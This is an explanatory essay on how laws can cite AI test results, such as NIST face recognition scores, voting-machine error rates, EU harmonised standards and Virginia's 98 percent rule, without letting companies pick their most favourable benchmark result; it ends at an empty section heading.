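# Writing AI evaluation results into law without inviting best-case benchmark selection

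## The parts of a legal rule that relies on an AI test

Some laws permit the sale or use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system only if it has reached a certain score in a test. Usually someone other than the lawmaker wrote the test, and the law refers to the result. An evaluation, here, is a test of how an AI system behaves or performs. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method, which people use to compare systems. The compliance clause is the sentence that makes legality depend on the result, and its wording can matter as much as the quality of the test.

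In an invented example, a company sells software that identifies people from photographs, and the law requires "98 percent accuracy". An outside laboratory finds that the software names the right person 99 percent of the time with studio portraits, 97 percent with webcam pictures and 81 percent with night-time street footage. The software is legal if it has to reach 98 percent in only one condition, but it falls far short if it has to do so in all three. It also fails on a plain average of the three scores, which is 92.3 percent. But if the laboratory pooled results from 9,000 portraits, 500 webcam pictures and 500 street images, the software got 9,800 of 10,000 right, which is exactly 98 percent, and it passes. Whichever reading applies, a police force that uses the software on night-time street footage gets a wrong or missing answer about one time in five.

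### Eight elements of a compliance clause

A complete clause settles eight matters. Each one that it leaves open becomes a choice for the company that has to comply.

| Element | What the clause should fix | What the company can choose if it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The named evaluation and who runs it | Whichever test gave the best result |
| Edition | The numbered or dated release of the test | An older and easier release |
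| Conditions | The datasets, image types, lighting or user groups that count | The circumstances that suit the product |
| Joining word | "Any", "every" or "average", with the weights for an average | The reading under which one good score is enough |
| Metric and operating threshold | Which errors count, and how similar two faces must be before the system reports a match | A flattering measure, or a setting no customer uses |
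| Pass mark | The required score and how to round it | Its own idea of "high accuracy", or 97.6 rounded up to 98 |
| System version | The exact build and configuration | A strong build for the laboratory and another for the market |
| Date or expiry | How recent the result must be and when it lapses | A pass from years ago |

These openings multiply the number of scores a company can choose from. With three tests, two editions of each, four conditions and three versions of the product, it has 72 scores, and under a loose clause only one has to reach the pass mark. Best-case selection means satisfying a rule with the most favourable of several available conditions, settings, versions or attempts. It does not require bad faith. A firm that tests only on studio portraits because it happens to own a lot of them has made the same selection as a firm that hid the street footage.

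Research on forecasting software illustrates how much the choice of datasets can affect a result. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked thirteen forecasting methods on subsets of thirteen public datasets and looked for the subsets that most favored each method. With just four datasets, which they describe as the usual number in published studies, 46 percent of the methods could rank first and 77 percent could rank in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40 percent. These percentages come from rankings in research papers and do not carry over to a legal pass mark, which is an absolute number, but a company that may choose its datasets can still determine much of its result that way.

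In face recognition, the test conditions probably leave the most room for picking a favorable result, because scores differ so much between them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the leading public tests. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, which summarizes the results as of April 2023, counted 45 of 105 algorithms above 99 percent when they searched for a mugshot among 1.6 million others. Only three stayed above 99 percent when the collection grew to 3 million and the two photographs were taken at least twelve years apart, and only three did so with webcam pictures. Newer algorithms may well do better, but a clause written in 2023 that required "99 percent in NIST testing" would have admitted either 45 products or three, depending on a condition it did not name.

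The rule should specify which version of the system was tested, because versions from the same developer can perform very differently. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) explains that the algorithms NIST tests are prototypes from developers' laboratories, and that versions from a single developer could differ tenfold in how often they missed a person. One of NEC's versions prepared images much faster than another but missed twenty times as many people. If a clause named only the supplier, a company could pass the test with the slower, more accurate version and sell the faster one. Chatbots have the same problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models. The site did not guarantee that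 the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

A rule also needs to define how much of the product the word "system" covers. In a 2022 trial by the US Department of Homeland Security, volunteers walked past cameras in small groups, and the Bipartisan Policy Center reports that about 97 percent of the errors came from the camera equipment and 3 percent from the matching algorithm. A rule that covered only the algorithm would have missed nearly all of these errors. The split would be different for a detective who uploads a still image.

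The edition and date of a test matter because tests become less informative as systems improve and developers learn the questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a single test item distinguishes between systems as φ(θ − c) × (1 − z). Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current systems, and z, from 0 to 1, is how far developers could have learned the item or prepared for it in advance. The function φ is largest when θ and c are equal, so an item becomes uninformative once it is easy for the best systems. Both problems make a test worse at ranking those systems. For a legal minimum, easy items are less of a problem than Esposito and Zhang's argument might suggest, since the rule may have worked if every product meets the safety standard. Prior exposure is more serious because a company can pass with answers its system has memorised,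 and the questions in an old edition are the most likely to have been memorised.

### What a "98 percent" score counts

The metric is the easiest of the eight elements to get wrong, because "accuracy" has several meanings, and software can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose the laboratory runs 2,000 searches with the photo software. In 1,000 of them the person in the photo is in the police database, and in the other 1,000 the person is not. The true positive rate is the share of the first 1,000 searches in which the software reports the right person. The false negative rate is the share of those searches in which it does not, so the two rates always add up to 100 percent. The false positive rate is the share of the other 1,000 searches in which the software reports somebody anyway.

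The software gives every comparison a similarity score and reports a match when the score exceeds its operating threshold. The next table shows invented counts for one program at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person reported | Right person missed | Stranger "matched" | True positive rate | False positive rate | All searches handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 970 | 30 | 10 | 97.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
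| Lowered | 985 | 15 | 250 | 98.5% | 25.0% | 86.75% |

At the normal threshold, the program meets a rule requiring 98 percent accuracy if "accuracy" means the share of all searches it handled correctly, but fails if it means the true positive rate. At the lowered threshold, the same algorithm fails under the first definition and passes under the second. By lowering the threshold, the company gets fifteen more correct identifications, but the software also links 240 more strangers to someone else's record. A program that returned the entire database for every photo would have a true positive rate of 100 percent.

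Real measurements also show that a true positive rate of 100 percent can describe both a useless configuration and a perfect one. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a facial recognition algorithm for the Home Office. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covered 3,513 searches for people in a database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 searches for people who were not in it. At a threshold of 1,000 on the algorithm's scale, the true positive rate was 100 percent, but the false positive rate was also 100 percent, because every search for someone not in the database produced a match. At 1,860 the false positive rate was 10 percent. Between 3,052 and 3,981 it was zero, and the true positive rate was still 100 percent.

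The National Physical Laboratory also examined a threshold that was too high. At 7,727 there were no false matches, but the true positive rate fell to 95.0 percent overall, 98.3 percent for Asian men and 90.2 percent for Black women. A rule that required 98 percent for at least one group would accept this setting. Nobody would need to use it, since a range of lower thresholds gave perfect results, but the test used mostly good photographs. Scores change with image quality, and the laboratory notes that users may have to adjust the threshold.

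A clause that counts true positives also has to fix the number of candidates the software returns, because a longer list gives it more chances to include the right face. In the laboratory's true positive rates above, a search counts only if the right person was the software's top match. The laboratory's general definition is wider and lets the right person appear anywhere on the list, however many candidates the user has asked for. The laboratory assumed that police would ask for up to 200 candidates in investigations after the event, and that an officer with a phone would ask for up to six.

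The usual remedy is to fix one error rate and measure the other. The Bipartisan Policy Center, for example, summarised identification results that give the miss rate at a threshold limiting false positives to 0.3 percent of searches. The strictness of that limit can decide whether a system passes. According to Grother and colleagues, the best algorithms of early 2021 missed only about 0.1 percent of people in a database of 12 million when the right person only had to rank first and no threshold applied. When the threshold allowed a false match in at most one in a thousand searches for people not in the database, the two most accurate algorithms missed between 3 and 5 percent. The best algorithms would therefore meet a requirement of 98 percent true positives on the first test and fail it on the second.

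### Four legal uses of a result

What a company gains from a favourable score depends on the score's legal effect. The strictest rule is a gate, which bars anyone from selling or using a product until it passes the test. Virginia's 98 percent rule for police face recognition, in the Code of Virginia's *§ 52-4.5. Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, was a gate until it expired on July 1, 2026. The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a brief for legislators, recommends that police buy only from suppliers with high accuracy across the relevant demographic groups in NIST's tests. It treats this as a minimum and also recommends testing each agency's system in actual use.

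A presumption of conformity is easier on the company. In the European Union, products that follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard requested by the European Commission, are presumed to meet the law. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden to public authorities, who must disprove conformity. The Commission has requested standards for accuracy and robustness, among other subjects. If such a standard didn't specify the test conditions, the company could rely on the conditions where its system performed best, and an official would have to find the conditions where it performed badly and prove that they mattered.

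When a high score triggers further duties, the developer has a reason to prefer a low one, so best-case selection means presenting the weakest result. The effect of the joining word also reverses, since a trigger that applies when any benchmark exceeds the threshold is stricter than one that requires every benchmark to exceed it. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators judge with tools that include benchmarks. The Act also presumes high impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a measure that does not depend on the developer's choice of test. One method in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, would combine a diverse set of benchmarks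 into a single measure of capability, which should reduce what a developer can gain from one conveniently poor result.

Disclosure is the least demanding requirement. *Article 15* in the European Commission's edition requires providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. It also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a number. A provider allowed to choose its own metric can report a score of 99 on one and omit a score of 81 on another without stating anything false.

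### Why lawmakers want outside results

Legislatures rarely have the staff to avoid these problems by writing their own tests. NIST has worked on biometric standards for two decades, and the Policing Project calls its expertise in face recognition unrivalled, though it is otherwise critical of relying on NIST's tests. Those tests run every supplier's algorithm on the same images, which a buyer could not do by comparing brochures. They also move faster than legislation. The 2021 edition by Grother and colleagues allowed each developer a new submission every four months.

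The resources that testing requires also matter. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on draft guidance for testing language models, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It adds that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", which makes it harder to base a statute on them.

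Independence is the strongest reason to require a third-party evaluation, one run by someone other than the developer or user. NIST keeps its face images away from developers so that they cannot train on them. It has since launched a programme that also uses blind test data for other AI models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But a third-party evaluation can be less independent than it looks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for auditors who can set the metrics themselves instead of validating what the company has already chosen. If a client sends an honest laboratory only studio portraits, the laboratory can correctly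 report 99 percent accuracy without having tested the system on any other kind of image.

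## How a law adopts a test written by someone else

Few outside tests are short enough to copy into a statute, so lawmakers who rely on one usually cite it instead. This is called incorporation by reference, and it gives the cited document legal force. A two-line citation can make an electrical code of several hundred pages binding on every builder in a state. The wording of the citation determines which text is binding and who can change it later. People who must obey the text also need some way to read it.

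### The federal procedure in the United States

A federal agency normally has to print a rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, before it can enforce the rule against people who had no other notice of it. Section 552(a) of title 5 of the U.S. Code makes an exception for outside documents. Material "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" counts as published if the agency incorporates it by reference with the approval of the Director of the Federal Register. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure in *Incorporation by Reference* (1 CFR Part 51).

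Suppose a federal agency wants to require that face recognition software meet a limit under a laboratory's published test method. In the preamble to its proposed rule, the agency summarises the method and explains how interested people can obtain it, or what the agency did to make it available. It then files a copy of the method with the Office of the Federal Register and sends a written request for approval at least 20 working days before it plans to submit the final rule for publication. Once the agency has met all the requirements, the Office's Director has 20 working days to answer. Printing the rule in the Federal Register does not by itself count as approval.

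In its citation, the agency must use the words "incorporated by reference" and give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. It must also make clear that the document is a requirement and tell readers where they can examine a copy. A clause that referred only to "NIST testing" would meet almost none of these requirements. But the procedure settles only the test and its edition, two of the eight elements of a compliance clause. A regulation could satisfy the Director and still let a company pick the most favourable condition in the document.

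Part 51 was designed for printed standards, but its list of eligible material includes "published data", so a table of test results might qualify. The Director also considers whether a publication is complete, easy to handle and, where applicable, bound and numbered. A ranking on a website would be hard to fit to these criteria. The Director also presumes that an agency should not incorporate its own publications, so the Department of Homeland Security, which runs face recognition trials, would find it easier to incorporate a NIST report than one of its own.

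The rules are less clear about how available a document has to be. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) records that petitioners asked for a definition of "reasonably available", and Part 51 still doesn't contain one. Agencies have to describe the access they have arranged, but there is no price limit. A manufacturer can easily pay a few hundred dollars for a test standard, but someone arrested after a false match may not be able to. It also isn't obvious whether that person belongs to the "class of persons affected" by a rule about software.

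The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 also directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses other standards instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president. The 2016 revision of OMB's Circular A-119 describes these bodies as having open and balanced participation, due process, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. Most AI benchmarks come from university groups, companies or a single government laboratory, so the statutory preference does not cover them. Agencies may still use them, but they cannot assume that anyone with an opposing interest had a say in the design.

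### One edition or every later one

A static reference fixes one edition of the outside document, while a dynamic reference follows later editions. Federal agencies may use only static references, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits each incorporation to the approved edition and excludes future amendments. To adopt a newer edition, the agency must publish a notice, amend its regulation, file the new text and notify the Director of the Federal Register.

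A dynamic reference saves that work, but it invites the objection that the legislature has given away its power to make law. If a statute requires products to pass "the current edition" of a private test, the test's owner can change what is legal without a vote by any elected body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. Courts in some states have refused to enforce references to future editions of private codes for a similar reason. Other courts have allowed them where the outside body writes its code for its own purposes and the statute merely uses it. An established electrical code fits that description well, but a benchmark that matters mainly because a statute cites it does not. The owner of such a benchmark would know that each revision determines which companies can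 sell their products.

The objection still applies, though less strongly, when the outside body is a government agency. A state that requires a passing score on whatever test NIST currently runs lets a federal laboratory set part of its criminal procedure or consumer law. NIST's researchers may add harder images for research and unintentionally make products illegal in that state.

Part 51 governs federal agencies, so state legislatures don't have to follow it. A state can cite a test by its nickname, leave out the date and keep no copy on file, unless its own constitution or drafting rules prevent this. No official equivalent to the Director will send the bill back. Congress doesn't have to follow the procedure either when it writes a statute, as it did for voting machines.

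### The voting-machine error rate of 2002

The Help America Vote Act became law on October 29, 2002, two years after a disputed presidential election drew attention to faulty voting equipment. Under the U.S. Code's *Voting systems standards*, every voting system used in a federal election has had to meet an error limit since January 1, 2006, not counting errors made by voters. Congress set the limit by referring to section 3.2.1 of the Federal Election Commission (FEC) standards "in effect on October 29, 2002". This is a careful static reference, with an issuer, a section number and a date. The FEC had approved the standards six months earlier, on April 30, according to its *Voting System Standards* (2002).

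Section 3.2.1 of the FEC's *Voting System Standards* (December 2001 draft) sets two error rates. The target for a machine is no more than one error in 10,000,000 ballot positions, but the test process may accept one in 500,000. A ballot position is any place a voter could mark, marked or not. NIST's *On Accuracy Benchmarks, Metrics, and Test Methods* (2006), a staff draft written for discussion, gives the same two figures for the final 2002 text.

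The difference between the two error rates is easier to see at the scale of an election. *General Core Requirements*, from the Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that now oversees these guidelines, assumes about 20 contests on a presidential ballot, an average of four positions per contest, and 120,000 ballots in a medium-sized county. That makes 9.6 million ballot positions. The county should expect about one error at the target rate and about 19 at the maximum rate allowed in testing. The statute requires compliance with the "error rate standards" in section 3.2.1 and does not rank the two rates. A manufacturer would naturally rely on the looser one, which is also the only one a laboratory could realistically test.

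The reason is the number of ballot positions the test needs. The procedure allowed a 5 percent risk of accepting a machine whose true error rate was worse than one in 500,000. NIST calculated that a laboratory needed 1,549,703 ballot positions to keep the risk that low. A machine with a true rate of exactly one in 500,000 makes 3.1 errors on average over that many positions, and the chance that it makes none is e^(−3.1), or about 4.5 percent. That volume is too small to show reliably whether a machine meets the target rate. A machine that makes one error per million positions, ten times the target rate, still has about a one-in-five chance of making no errors in the test.

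The NIST staff also found problems with what the standards measured. The limit applied separately to each step, such as detecting a mark on paper or storing a selection in memory. Laboratories could not observe most of these steps, so the staff called the requirements untestable. No one could calculate the whole machine's error rate from the rates of its parts either, because later steps can amplify or correct an earlier error. The test procedure did not distinguish ballot positions from votes. It also allowed for only one error per position, although a faulty machine can invent any number of extra votes. Laboratories could also bypass parts of the machine that a real election would use.

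Later guidelines addressed much of this. The NIST draft proposed counting errors in the machine's reported totals, with a limit of one in 10,000,000. The recommended guidelines that include the EAC chapter kept the new measure but set the limit at one in 125,000 votes. That is roughly equal to the earlier limit of one in 500,000 ballot positions, because the drafters assumed four ballot positions for every vote. Someone who compared only the numbers would conclude that the rule had become four times more lenient.

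The EAC's *Requirements for VVSG 2.0* (2021) sets a stricter test, in which a machine must read at least 10,000,000 ballot positions without an error. If a laboratory chooses to test more positions, the machine must still make no errors. A machine with a true error rate of one in 500,000 would almost certainly fail. Even a machine that exactly met the old target of one in 10,000,000 would fail about 63 percent of the time.

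The statute still refers to the 2002 text. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* lists three later editions of the guidelines, from 2005, 2015 and 2021, but they are voluntary under federal law. The EAC says that states may adopt all, some or none of the guidelines, and that most use at least some. In those states the old reference probably does little harm. Elsewhere, the only federal requirement for counting accuracy is one that NIST staff considered partly untestable four years after Congress adopted it.

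Freezing the edition meant that nobody could quietly loosen the limit after 2002, and manufacturers knew what they had to meet. The mistake was not scheduling a review, because Congress then had to pass a new law to correct a technical error in a document it had not written.

### Why a test result is harder to adopt than a standard

Despite its faults, the voting law adopted a limit and a way of measuring it, rather than a list of machines that had passed. A technical standard describes what any product must do, including products that do not exist yet. A test result can't do this because it only describes how one version of one product performed on a particular day.

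A law can refer to a published table of results as it stood on a certain date or as it is updated, and both cause problems. If the law fixes the date, companies that enter the market later can never comply, and old versions remain approved after better ones have replaced them. If the law follows the updates, a product can become legal or illegal when the laboratory adds a new submission, corrects a scoring error or removes an algorithm at the developer's request.

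The test can also disappear. NIST ran its Face Recognition Vendor Test under that name for more than two decades, then split it in 2023 into one programme for recognising faces and another for analysing them, both with new names. A court would probably treat the recognition programme as the successor, but a careful drafter would not leave this to a court. The company Hugging Face closed its Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely used ranking of language models, in March 2025. If a statute had required a minimum score on it, no new model could have complied after that.

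Standards bodies also change their documents, but they do it in numbered editions, after a consultation and a vote. Committee members may have their own interests, but everyone can see that a new edition exists and what it replaced. The people who maintain a benchmark can usually replace questions, change the scoring program or add a category whenever they like, often for good reasons, such as finding that the answers have leaked. Researchers can cope with this by noting the date they ran the test. But if a law requires a product to pass the benchmark, the same product could be legal or illegal depending on the date it was tested.

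### The European route

The European Union tries to use outside expertise while keeping a public body in control of what has legal effect. The Commission first formally asks one or more of the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to draft a standard. Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that these are private organisations that operate under EU law. For the AI Act, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the standards. National standards bodies then comment and vote on the draft, and the Commission checks the result against its request.

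Products that follow the standard get the presumption of conformity only after the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The reference gives the standard's number and year but not its text. A revised edition doesn't give products the presumption until the Commission publishes a new reference, so in American terms the system is static. This also answers much of the delegation objection, because a public authority decides on each edition. In practice, the Commission depends heavily on the drafters because it has fewer specialists than the committee whose work it reviews.

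Harmonised standards remain voluntary. A company may prove another way that its product meets the law, but few want to, because they would have to persuade the authorities without the presumption of conformity. Kaminski and Selbst describe the AI Act as a "legal exoskeleton", a hard shell of law around softer technical standards. They think this structure threatens both the Act's substance and its legitimacy. For example, what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy will depend largely on a standard that no parliament has debated.

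The system also depends on the standards arriving on time. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 30, 2025. They missed it, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. Under Article 41 of the Act, if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can adopt common specifications. These are its own technical requirements, and they carry the same presumption. A company that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission may adopt them only if no reference to a suitable harmonised standard has appeared in the Official Journal and none is likely to appear within a reasonable time. Once a harmonised standard does arrive, the Commission repeals the specifications that overlap with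 it.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, so the Court can interpret it. The case concerned a youth centre in Dublin whose floors cracked because the stone beneath them contained pyrite and swelled. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked how to read the European standard for such material. Products that meet the standard are presumed fit for use, but the Court of Justice held that this presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was good enough under the contract. The builder also did not have to prove a breach in the way the standard set out.

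If the second half of that ruling applies to AI systems, a police force might be able to use its own records to show that software was unfit for street footage, even if the software had a valid presumption of conformity. But the ruling concerned an older directive on construction products, and it is uncertain how far it carries over to the AI Act. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, which makes the Court's role in overseeing it less clear. Questions about the standards may reach the Court mainly through contract disputes like the one in Dublin.

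### Who may read the adopted text

Standards organisations hold the copyright in their documents and pay for part of their work by selling them. A law that incorporates a standard by reference can therefore include text that people have to buy before they can read it. The non-profit Public.Resource.Org, which posts legal texts online, has challenged this in the United States and Europe.

In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), three American standards organisations tried to stop Public.Resource.Org from posting standards that governments had incorporated into law. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled that posting them for non-commercial purposes is fair use, an exception to copyright. The court did not hold that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. The law is less settled for businesses. In October 2024, a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to order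 UpCodes, a commercial website for building codes, to take down ASTM's standards while their lawsuit continued. The judge thought UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair use defence.

In the European case, C-588/21 P, Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards organisations' commercial interests. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal in March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in letting people read harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

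More access is better for a conventional standard, because a manufacturer who reads the whole text is more likely to comply with it. But publishing the questions in an AI test can ruin it, which is why NIST withholds its face images. A law can still require the laboratory to publish its method, the kinds of images, the number of searches and the scoring rules, but the people subject to that law must accept that part of what determines a product's legality will stay secret. Neither court had to consider this secrecy, because the documents before them contained no hidden test items.

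### Voluntary frameworks as a legal defence

American state laws on AI have mostly avoided these difficulties by citing guides to good management instead of tests. The two most common are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling risks from AI, and ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that states give these documents quite different legal effects.

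Texas rewards companies for following outside standards. A company that complies with the NIST framework or another recognised one can raise an affirmative defence, which, if proven, protects it from liability even if the state proves a violation. The statute refers to the "most recent version" of a NIST document, so the reference is dynamic. The defence applies to violations that the company discovers through its own internal review. Colorado's 2024 act offered a similar defence and also required companies that used high-risk systems to align their risk management with such a framework. A state working group later proposed a revision that did not mention outside standards. California requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose whether and how far they incorporate national and international standards, and Fryc describes New York's approach as similar. Montana has a narrow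 law that requires those who use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers external standards.

The bills that Fryc reviewed extend these models. Under a Washington bill, a company that followed NIST's framework or ISO 42001 would have a presumption of conformity. Europe does much the same, but there a public body approves each edition. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would offer a safe harbour that protects developers from certain product liability lawsuits. Developers would have to test and audit their systems "consistent with industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet that includes the results of attempts to make the system misbehave. A New York bill would let the attorney general designate which standards count besides NIST's. Most of the other bills leave open which standards count.

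If a law accepts any "nationally or internationally recognized" framework, a company can choose the least demanding one, which is another form of best-case selection. Colorado's act tried to limit this by requiring other frameworks to be substantially equivalent to its own requirements or stricter, but someone still has to make the comparison. New York's approach at least puts a public official in charge of the list.

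More fundamentally, these frameworks do not set pass marks. Under NIST's, an organisation measures and manages the risks of its system, but decides for itself how much error is acceptable. The supplier in the earlier example could record that its software finds the right person in only 81 percent of night-time street images, assign someone to monitor the problem and continue selling. That might well satisfy the framework. The defence usefully gives companies a reason to look for failures, but a court cannot tell from it whether the product works well enough.

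Voluntary standards can affect a lawsuit even where no statute mentions them. Courts in negligence cases have long accepted industry standards as evidence of what a careful company would do, and Fryc expects them to treat AI frameworks the same way. In product liability cases, most states also let a jury hear whether the manufacturer followed industry standards. But compliance does not always protect a company from punitive damages, which courts award for especially bad conduct. One exception Fryc lists is a manufacturer that met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned anyone. A supplier that has measured the 81 percent and advertises only the 99 percent from studio portraits could be in a similar position.

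## Virginia's 98 percent rule for police face recognition

From July 1, 2022 until July 1, 2026, Virginia's police could lawfully use only face recognition algorithms that had scored at least 98 percent for true positives in NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. The act, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), required an algorithm to reach that score "within one or more datasets relevant to the application", so one relevant dataset was enough. It also required "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender, but set no numerical limit on those variations.

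### How the wording changed

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police, but not the State Police, from buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. The ban took effect that July. Recent crimes in Northern Virginia, including a series of murders, came up often when legislators discussed lifting it, according to *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) by the Security Industry Association, a trade group that supported lifting the ban. On January 21, 2022, Senator Scott Surovell introduced Senate Bill 741 and Delegate Jay Leftwich introduced a companion, House Bill 1339.

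The Senate bill narrowly became law. LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022) shows that the House of Delegates defeated it 53 to 46 on March 3, then passed it 54 to 42 six days later. On April 27 the House tied 49 to 49 on the governor's changes, then accepted them 50 to 46 in a second vote.

The accuracy requirement took two forms during those three months:

| Date in 2022 | Document | What 98 percent applied to |
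|---|---|---|
| January 21 | House Bill 1339 as introduced, in the state budget office's summary | "All demographic groups" |
| February 9 | Senate Bill 741, Senate committee version | One or more relevant datasets |
| February 10 | House Bill 1339, House committee version | One or more relevant datasets |
| February 24 | Senate Bill 741, House committee version | One or more relevant datasets |
| April 27 | Senate Bill 741 as enacted | One or more relevant datasets |
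| After enactment | Official summary of Senate Bill 741 | "All demographic groups" |

The summary in the first row comes from the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *2022 Fiscal Impact Statement* (2022). If it was accurate, the House bill began with a worst-case requirement, under which the lowest-scoring group determines the result, and lost it within three weeks. But the summary is weak evidence of the first draft's wording. Plural's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) reproduces four official summaries of the Senate bill. They describe different sets of permitted uses, but all four apply the 98 percent figure "across all demographic groups". At least some of them describe versions whose actual wording was "one or more datasets". The budget office may have paraphrased the House bill just as loosely.

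The Virginia General Assembly's Senate committee version included the dataset wording by February 9, and the wording remained through every later vote. The companion bill, the General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1339* (2022), adopted the same wording the day after the Senate committee did. The House committee version, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 741* (2022), kept the wording and added an expiry date and a study of how police used the technology.

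Most people who followed the bill would have learned of a different rule. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reported that the software needed 98 percent accuracy across all demographic groups. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, which trains prosecutors and police, used the same sentence in its *2026 Legislative Update* (2026).

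An algorithm can pass one version and fail the other. Suppose it finds 99 percent of the men and 97 percent of the women in a dataset with equal numbers of each. Its overall score is 98 percent, so it meets the first requirement of the enacted text but fails the rule in the summary. Whether the enacted text would have excluded it depends on whether a gap of two percentage points is "minimal". Neither version limited false matches or specified which kinds of photograph counted.

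### What NIST measured

NIST runs two kinds of face recognition test. In one-to-one verification, the software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In one-to-many identification, the software searches a collection of photographs for the person in a given photograph, as it must when a detective has a picture of an unknown suspect.

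NIST describes one-to-many accuracy with two error rates:

- FNIR(N, R, T), the false negative identification rate, is the share of searches for people in the collection that fail to return the right person among the top R candidates with a score of at least T.
- FPIR(N, T), the false positive identification rate, is the share of searches for people outside the collection that still return somebody with a score of at least T.

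N is the number of people in the collection, and T is the operating threshold. The true positive rate is 1 − FNIR, so Virginia's pass mark required an FNIR of at most 0.02. The act did not fix N, R or T. It also didn't mention FPIR, although NIST's key to these measures shows that adjusting the threshold to reduce one error rate raises the other.

The photographs matter as much as the settings. An older NIST report, on algorithms that developers submitted in November 2018, used 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits, 3.2 million webcam images, 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs, and 200,000 side views. Neurotechnology, a company that takes part in the test, gives a later list of eight experiments for investigative searches in *FRVT 1:N Identification*. The last column below roughly compares them with police work and is not part of NIST's design.

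| Collection | Photograph searched | People in collection | Closest police use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | Mugshot | 1.6 million | Identifying someone in custody |
| Mugshots | Mugshot | 12 million | The same, with a very large database |
| Mugshots | Mugshot at least 12 years apart | 3 million | Matching an old record |
| Mugshots | Webcam picture | 1.6 million | Searching with a poor indoor image |
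| Mugshots | Side view | 1.6 million | Searching for someone who faces away from the camera |
| Visa photographs | Border photograph | 1.6 million | Checking travel documents |
| Visa photographs | Kiosk photograph | 1.6 million | Checking travel documents |
| Border photographs | Border photograph at least 10 years apart | 1.6 million | Checking an old travel record |

None of these is a frame from a street camera. NIST excluded recognition of people in video from an earlier one-to-many report because it had tested that separately.

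Neurotechnology reports that its algorithm had an FNIR of 0.65 percent, or a true positive rate of 99.35 percent, when searching mugshots of 12 million people at a threshold that limits false positives. If a mugshot search was relevant to the application, this result alone met the act's numerical requirement, regardless of how the algorithm performed on webcam pictures and side views. The Bipartisan Policy Center's summary showed that far fewer algorithms did well on webcam pictures than on ordinary mugshots when Virginia's rule was new.

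Suppliers had many results to choose from. Incode, another supplier, counted 527 algorithms from 158 developers in NIST's 2024 report. The test also continued after Virginia's rule ended. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the one-to-many benchmark six weeks after the act expired.

### The purchasing directive of June 2025

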